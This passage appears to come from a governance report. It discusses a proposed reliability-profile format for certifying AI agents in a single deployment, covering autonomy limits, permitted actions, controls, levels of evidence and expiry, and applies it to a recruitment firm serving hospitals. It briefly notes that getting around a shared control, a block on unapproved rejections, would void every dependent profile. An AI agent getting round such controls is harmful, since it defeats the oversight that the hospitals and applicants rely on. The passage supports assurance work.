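A common format could make reuse easier. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for banks that the recruitment firm could adapt. Each profile is a claim that an agent works reliably in a single deployment within four limits: its level of autonomy, its setting, its permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls around it. The profile also lists the evidence, the minimum results, an expiry date and the changes that would void the profile. A failed safety minimum blocks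 the profile even if the average result is good.

The evidence has three levels of strength. At level one, the institution compiles a profile from its own documents. At level two, it tests the agent in the environment where it will run. At level three, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. The recruitment firm could use a level-two profile for its own assessment and pay for level three when a customer or regulator wants outside evidence, without changing the format.

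Hsu and colleagues let a shared platform have its own profile, which the agents built on it can cite. The firm could create one for the mail service that blocks unapproved rejections at every hospital, test the block once, and cite the result in each hospital's profile. But if anyone found a way around the block, those profiles would all become void at once.

Each hospital would still need its own profile, because databases, permissions and applicants differ between hospitals. The proposal is a working draft circulated for comment in September 2026, and no regulator in the regimes above has agreed to accept such a profile. The proposal also leaves out fairness, data governance and legal compliance, so the firm would still have to keep its bias tests and much of its EU file.
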